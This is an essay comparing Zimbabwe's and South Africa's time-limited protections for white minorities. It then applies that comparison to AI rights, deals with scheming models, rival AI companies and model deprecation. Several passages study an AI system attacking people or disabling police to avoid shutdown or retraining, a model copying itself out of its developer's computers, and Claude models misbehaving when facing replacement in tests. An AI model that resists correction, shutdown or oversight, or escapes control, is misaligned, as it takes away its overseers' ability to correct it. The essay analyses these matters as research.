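Zimbabwe, South Africa's northern neighbour, also gave its white minority guarantees for fixed terms. White settlers had ruled the country as Rhodesia and fought a long war against two African nationalist movements. In December 1979 the parties signed a British-mediated agreement at Lancaster House in London. Robert Mugabe's party won the election that followed.

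The new constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the main chamber of Parliament for white voters, who made up about 3% of the population. For seven years Parliament could abolish these seats only by a unanimous vote, and it abolished them in 1987, as soon as that period ended. For ten years Parliament also needed a unanimous vote to weaken the bill of rights. Its property clause let the state force the sale of farmland for resettlement only if the owner was not fully using it. The state had to pay promptly and in full, and owners could take the money abroad.

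| | Zimbabwe | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Political guarantee | 20 reserved seats for white voters, for seven years | Cabinet posts for any party with 20 seats, for five years |
| Protection of land | Special protection for ten years | No expiry date; courts decide disputes over compensation |
| Position once the guarantees ended | Ruling party could amend the constitution alone | ANC could amend most of it alone only from 2003 to 2009 |
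| Large-scale seizure of farms | From 2000 | None by late 2026 |

Mugabe's government largely respected the land clause while it was in force. After the clause expired in 1990, Parliament amended the constitution and passed a law that allowed the compulsory purchase of farms in full use. The ruling party had won 117 of the 120 elected seats that year, so it could easily meet a two-thirds requirement. But the state took relatively little land by force during the 1990s.

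The seizures began in February 2000, after voters rejected a new constitution that Mugabe backed. Veterans of the independence war and other supporters of the ruling party occupied white-owned farms, and the police mostly let them stay. A new opposition party, which many white farmers supported, came close to winning the parliamentary election in June. The Supreme Court ruled against the land programme, and the government then forced the chief justice out. Within a decade, only a few hundred of more than 4,000 white commercial farmers were still on their land.

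Zimbabwe's government had depended on those farmers for exports, food and jobs. The economy shrank for most of the following decade, as Mugabe's ministers had good reason to expect. Economic need had restrained them for 20 years, but it no longer did when they were about to lose power. This seriously weakens any explanation of South Africa's outcome that relies mainly on the ANC's need for investment.

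A minority's willingness to accept a guarantee does not show that it will be safe afterwards, especially if the people who decide are older than those who will bear the loss. Suppose that white Zimbabweans in 1980 expected 0.5 a year for ten years, 0.35 a year for the next ten, and nothing after that. With d at 0.9, the whole sequence is worth 0.405 a year, slightly more than the 0.4 from holding on, so they would have accepted the deal even if they had foreseen the seizures.

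Comparing South Africa with Zimbabwe shows that a minority may not be safe after a guarantee ends, even if the government kept it for its full term. The danger also need not come as soon as the guarantee expires, since Zimbabwe's land occupations began ten years after its land clause ended.

Comparing South Africa with Zimbabwe cannot show which difference between them mattered most. South Africa had a larger white minority, a more industrial economy, stronger opposition parties and a property clause without an end date. Its courts kept their independence, and its ruling party had a two-thirds majority for only a few years. These differences would all have favoured the same outcome, so two cases are not enough to separate their effects. South African politicians could also see what the farm seizures had done to Zimbabwe, which may have made them more cautious.

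The ANC has faced something like Mugabe's situation only once, in 2024, when it lost its majority and the largest opposition party was the DA, which most white voters supported. The ANC responded by bringing the DA into the government.

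## What time-limited protection implies for transfers of power involving AI systems

In 1993 the NP had to decide whether to trust a side that would soon be stronger. Researchers and AI companies now write about similar problems. People may one day have to live with AI systems more powerful than they are. Companies and states have to deal with rivals that may overtake them. AI models, if they have interests at all, depend on developers who regularly replace them. Anything South Africa's settlement suggests about these situations is an untested inference from one case.

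### Why people and AI systems might strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers an AI system roughly as capable as people, with goals that partly conflict with those of the company that owns it. The law treats the system as property, so the company can switch it off or retrain it. The company has good reason to do so, because a system that shared more of the company's goals would be worth more. A system that could plan ahead would foresee this and have a reason to resist. Police and governments would back the company, so the system would also have a reason to disable them. Neither side could safely stop at a limited attack, because the other might recover and retaliate.

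| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave it alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Shutting the system down or retraining it counts as an attack. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

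Threatening the system with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A simple right not to be deleted might not help either, since it makes the system better off only by making people worse off. The system needs more than 1,000 to stop fighting, and people need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer a deal to leaving the system alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to people, they can meet both conditions by giving up 1,500, but if it is worth 3,999, no amount meets both.

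Such a right is also hard to trust, because people would be tempted to withdraw it as AI systems grew stronger. A system that expected its protection to lapse would have the same reason to attack as an unprotected one. Salib and Goldstein show this in a footnote by adding one unprotected round to the end of a series of protected ones, which is the same structure as a sunset clause.

### Trade with no last round

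Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as companies can. Courts can enforce small trades, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine, but they could not enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because breaking it might destroy the courts too. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more to a side than the 5,000 units it would gain from a successful attack.

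The argument requires that nobody knows in advance when the trading will end. Salib and Goldstein accept this, yet in their appendix the two sides cooperate in a game with only three rounds. They cooperate because an attacker always ends with a total of 10, whatever it earned earlier, while a side that completes three trades worth 4 each ends with 12. If the attacker could keep the 8 it had earned from two trades, attacking in the last round would bring its total to 18. Its opponent would foresee this and have a reason to attack earlier.

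They also leave out discounting and suggest that including it would only require more trades. But if each trade is worth slightly less than the one before by a constant percentage, the total has a limit. It can pass 5,000 only if each trade is worth more than 99.94% of the previous one. With one trade a day, this means the value of a trade can fall by no more than about a fifth in a year. On these numbers, a 25% yearly chance that people would repeal the rights would be enough to make attacking more profitable.

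South Africa's cabinet guarantee had a known end date, and nobody attacked as it approached. White South Africans kept their votes, courts and property after the guarantee ended, which may suggest that an end date is less dangerous when only part of the protection ends. An AI system whose only protection expired on a fixed date would be much closer to the final round in Salib and Goldstein's footnote, as would people whose safety depended on an AI system's promise to leave them alone for five years.

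### Objections and smaller bargains

Rights could make AI systems more dangerous, because a system could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such spending and make continued rights conditional on obedience. They concede that a system with nothing to fear from a war and nothing to gain from human work would have no reason to keep trading with humans.

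One argument for expecting people to stay useful for a long time is comparative advantage. A system that is better than people at everything can still gain by leaving its less valuable tasks to them. This argument fails if the system would gain more from the energy those people need to survive than from their work.

Some experts worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict, and that the methods for resolving those conflicts could extend to AI. Salib and Goldstein reply instead that people would probably override the rights after a frightening incident. That reply weakens their own case, because a system that expects to lose its rights in a crisis has less reason to rely on them.

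*Against Coercion* (2026) goes to the other extreme, proposing that AI systems have an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computing resources they need. A permanent right might be more credible, but people would have no lawful way to correct it if it proved to be a mistake, a problem that countries with permanent minority vetoes have also had.

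Other researchers look for bargains that require less trust. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, suggest paying AI systems that conspire against their developers if they admit it and cooperate. A system strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but a weaker one might have no better option. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that the parties can verifiably complete soon, so that nothing depends on people keeping a promise for years. South Africa's experience is consistent with this. A police officer who had received amnesty needed nothing more from the government, while Afrikaners who had accepted a promise of talks about a *volkstaat* depended entirely on the government to keep it.

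Even for a quick deal, the AI system has to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out how vulnerable AI systems are to deception, given how much people control. Developers routinely lie to models during tests, according to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*. The draft policy builds on Lukas Finnveden's proposal that companies explain in advance when they intend to be honest with their models. An independent foundation could hold the payment, so that a model would mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company.

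### Rivals whose lead may not last

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something close to a temporary guarantee between AI companies. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and is usually lower for more capable models.

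Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, responded by publishing his company's figures. He warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A company could respect the limit and still pull ahead through later training, or use the wait to develop better training methods.

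The companies also have a commitment problem. A leader that stops at a limit lets its rivals catch up, and then has less power to punish them for exceeding the limit. Sharing data makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also help competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures OpenAI shared give competitors a clearer picture of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

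States would find agreement harder still, because no court has authority over them. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that major powers would need treaties on sharing resources, probably with AI systems helping to monitor and enforce them. States may also have to make such deals early. According to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), some bargains benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out.

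South Africa's negotiators were in that position in 1993. If NP leaders overestimated their party's prospects, one could infer that uncertainty can lead a side to accept a short term of protection that it will later regret.

### Models awaiting replacement

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released AI models, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model about its preferences when retiring it, but does not promise to act on them.

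Safety was one of its reasons, because some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Joe Slovo had similarly thought that civil servants would be less likely to help saboteurs if their jobs and pensions were secure.

Anthropic later did more for one model, Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter for weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic did not promise this treatment to other models, since the cost rises with each one it keeps running. *Model deprecations* repeats the commitment to preserve weights and says Anthropic hopes to make past models public again.

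Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps go beyond anything seen at other AI labs. But Anthropic named no outside body that could enforce them, and a model cannot sue because the law treats it as property. The minimum term also ends if the company closes, when someone else might have to decide what to do with the weights.

Storing a model's weights protects its existence but not its role. Salib and Goldstein describe a company that may not delete an old model but gives nearly all its computers to the successor. South African officials were in a similar position, since their pensions were safer than their jobs. The comparison is imperfect because a retired clerk could spend his pension, whereas a stored model can do nothing until someone runs it.

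### Which of South Africa's conditions hold

The table takes the conditions that helped white South Africans accept a short guarantee and applies them to AI. All its entries are inferences.

| Condition | People facing stronger AI systems | Rival companies or states | Models awaiting replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable position after expiry | Unknown, possibly none | Likely for a company, less certain for a state | Stored weights, while the company lasts |
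| Courts | Only while AI systems have reason to obey them | Useful between companies, weak between states | None that a model can use |
| Mutual dependence | Strong now, but may fade | Some, through trade and shared suppliers | Mostly ends when the successor is ready |
| Exit | None | Companies can sell up, states cannot | Only by escaping |
| Gradual transfer of force | Depends on the speed of progress | Depends on whether one breakthrough decides the race | No, replacement can be sudden |

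Companies come closest to the South African conditions. An overtaken company still has customers, property and legal rights, so it can withstand losing a temporary protection.

Leaving would work very differently for an AI system. The ANC had a reason for restraint because white taxpayers could emigrate if it treated them badly. If a model copied itself out of its developer's computers, people would have a reason to attack it.

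People facing much stronger AI systems would have the least protection. They hold most of the power now, as the NP did in 1990, but after a transfer they might have no credible threat and nothing the AI systems needed. If South Africa's experience carries over, they would gain more from keeping any transfer slow and reversible than from promises about what follows.

### How long is five years?

The right length for a guarantee depends on how far the balance of power moves while it lasts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, give one measure of the pace of AI progress, using OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss on a fixed set of code, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as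 fast. At the new rate, an improvement that used to take five years takes about eight and a half months.

The faster rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that delayed research and larger training runs then produced gains at the same time. Loss also does not measure who would win a conflict, so nobody can use it to convert South Africa's five years into an equivalent term for AI.

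The South African case shows why a fixed term is risky. South Africa's five years covered one parliament and most of the merger of the armies. But a five-year promise between AI companies could outlast several generations of models and the balance of power that made it acceptable. A term of a few months might end before anyone could detect a breach and take it to court.

### Dates and events

Tying a protection's expiry to an event avoids the need to guess how fast AI will improve. The Constitutional Principles bound the drafters of the final constitution until the Constitutional Court certified their text. Pachocki's limits would similarly stay in place until a company met its monitoring milestone. In both cases delay extends the protection, so the side that wants it to end has to meet the condition.

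Salib and Goldstein tie the start of AI rights to an event. They would grant these rights, at the latest, when the first system can threaten people but not reliably defeat them. They prefer to act earlier, because people may not recognise that moment when it comes.

Someone has to judge whether an event has happened. South Africa gave this job to a court, which refused the first text even though the ANC supported it. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the limits on its own. Without an outside assessor, each would decide whether its own monitoring was good enough while its rivals might be catching up.

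The judgement is also becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. A date is much simpler to check, since nobody could dispute that 30 April 1999 had arrived.

The event that ends a temporary limit may also never happen, which would make the limit permanent. South Africa's negotiators dealt with this by combining an event with a deadline. The Constitutional Assembly had two years to pass a text, and missing the deadline would have started the deadlock-breaking procedure without ending the Principles. By inference, an agreement on AI could require reviews on fixed dates but keep the protection in place until an independent body certified that the event had happened.

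### Where the comparison fails

South Africa's guarantees came from the ANC, which was about to become the stronger side and whose restraint the NP was going to need. Most proposals for AI reverse this, with people making promises to systems that are still weaker than they are. Such promises may encourage those systems to cooperate early, but they do not bind the systems later if they become stronger.

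The ANC that governed in 1999 was also recognisably the party that had negotiated in 1993. But a developer can copy, retrain or replace an AI system, and the resulting system may have different goals and no reason to honour an earlier bargain. The NP's negotiators could check what they were told with lawyers, journalists and foreign governments, whereas a model may have only the information its developer provides.

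Finally, the ANC had a claim to govern that AI systems do not have. It represented the majority that apartheid had shut out of power, and the guarantees were among the concessions made to end that injustice. People who declined to hand power to AI systems would not be defending a comparable wrong. They could reasonably refuse a transfer, even on terms as generous as those the NP obtained.
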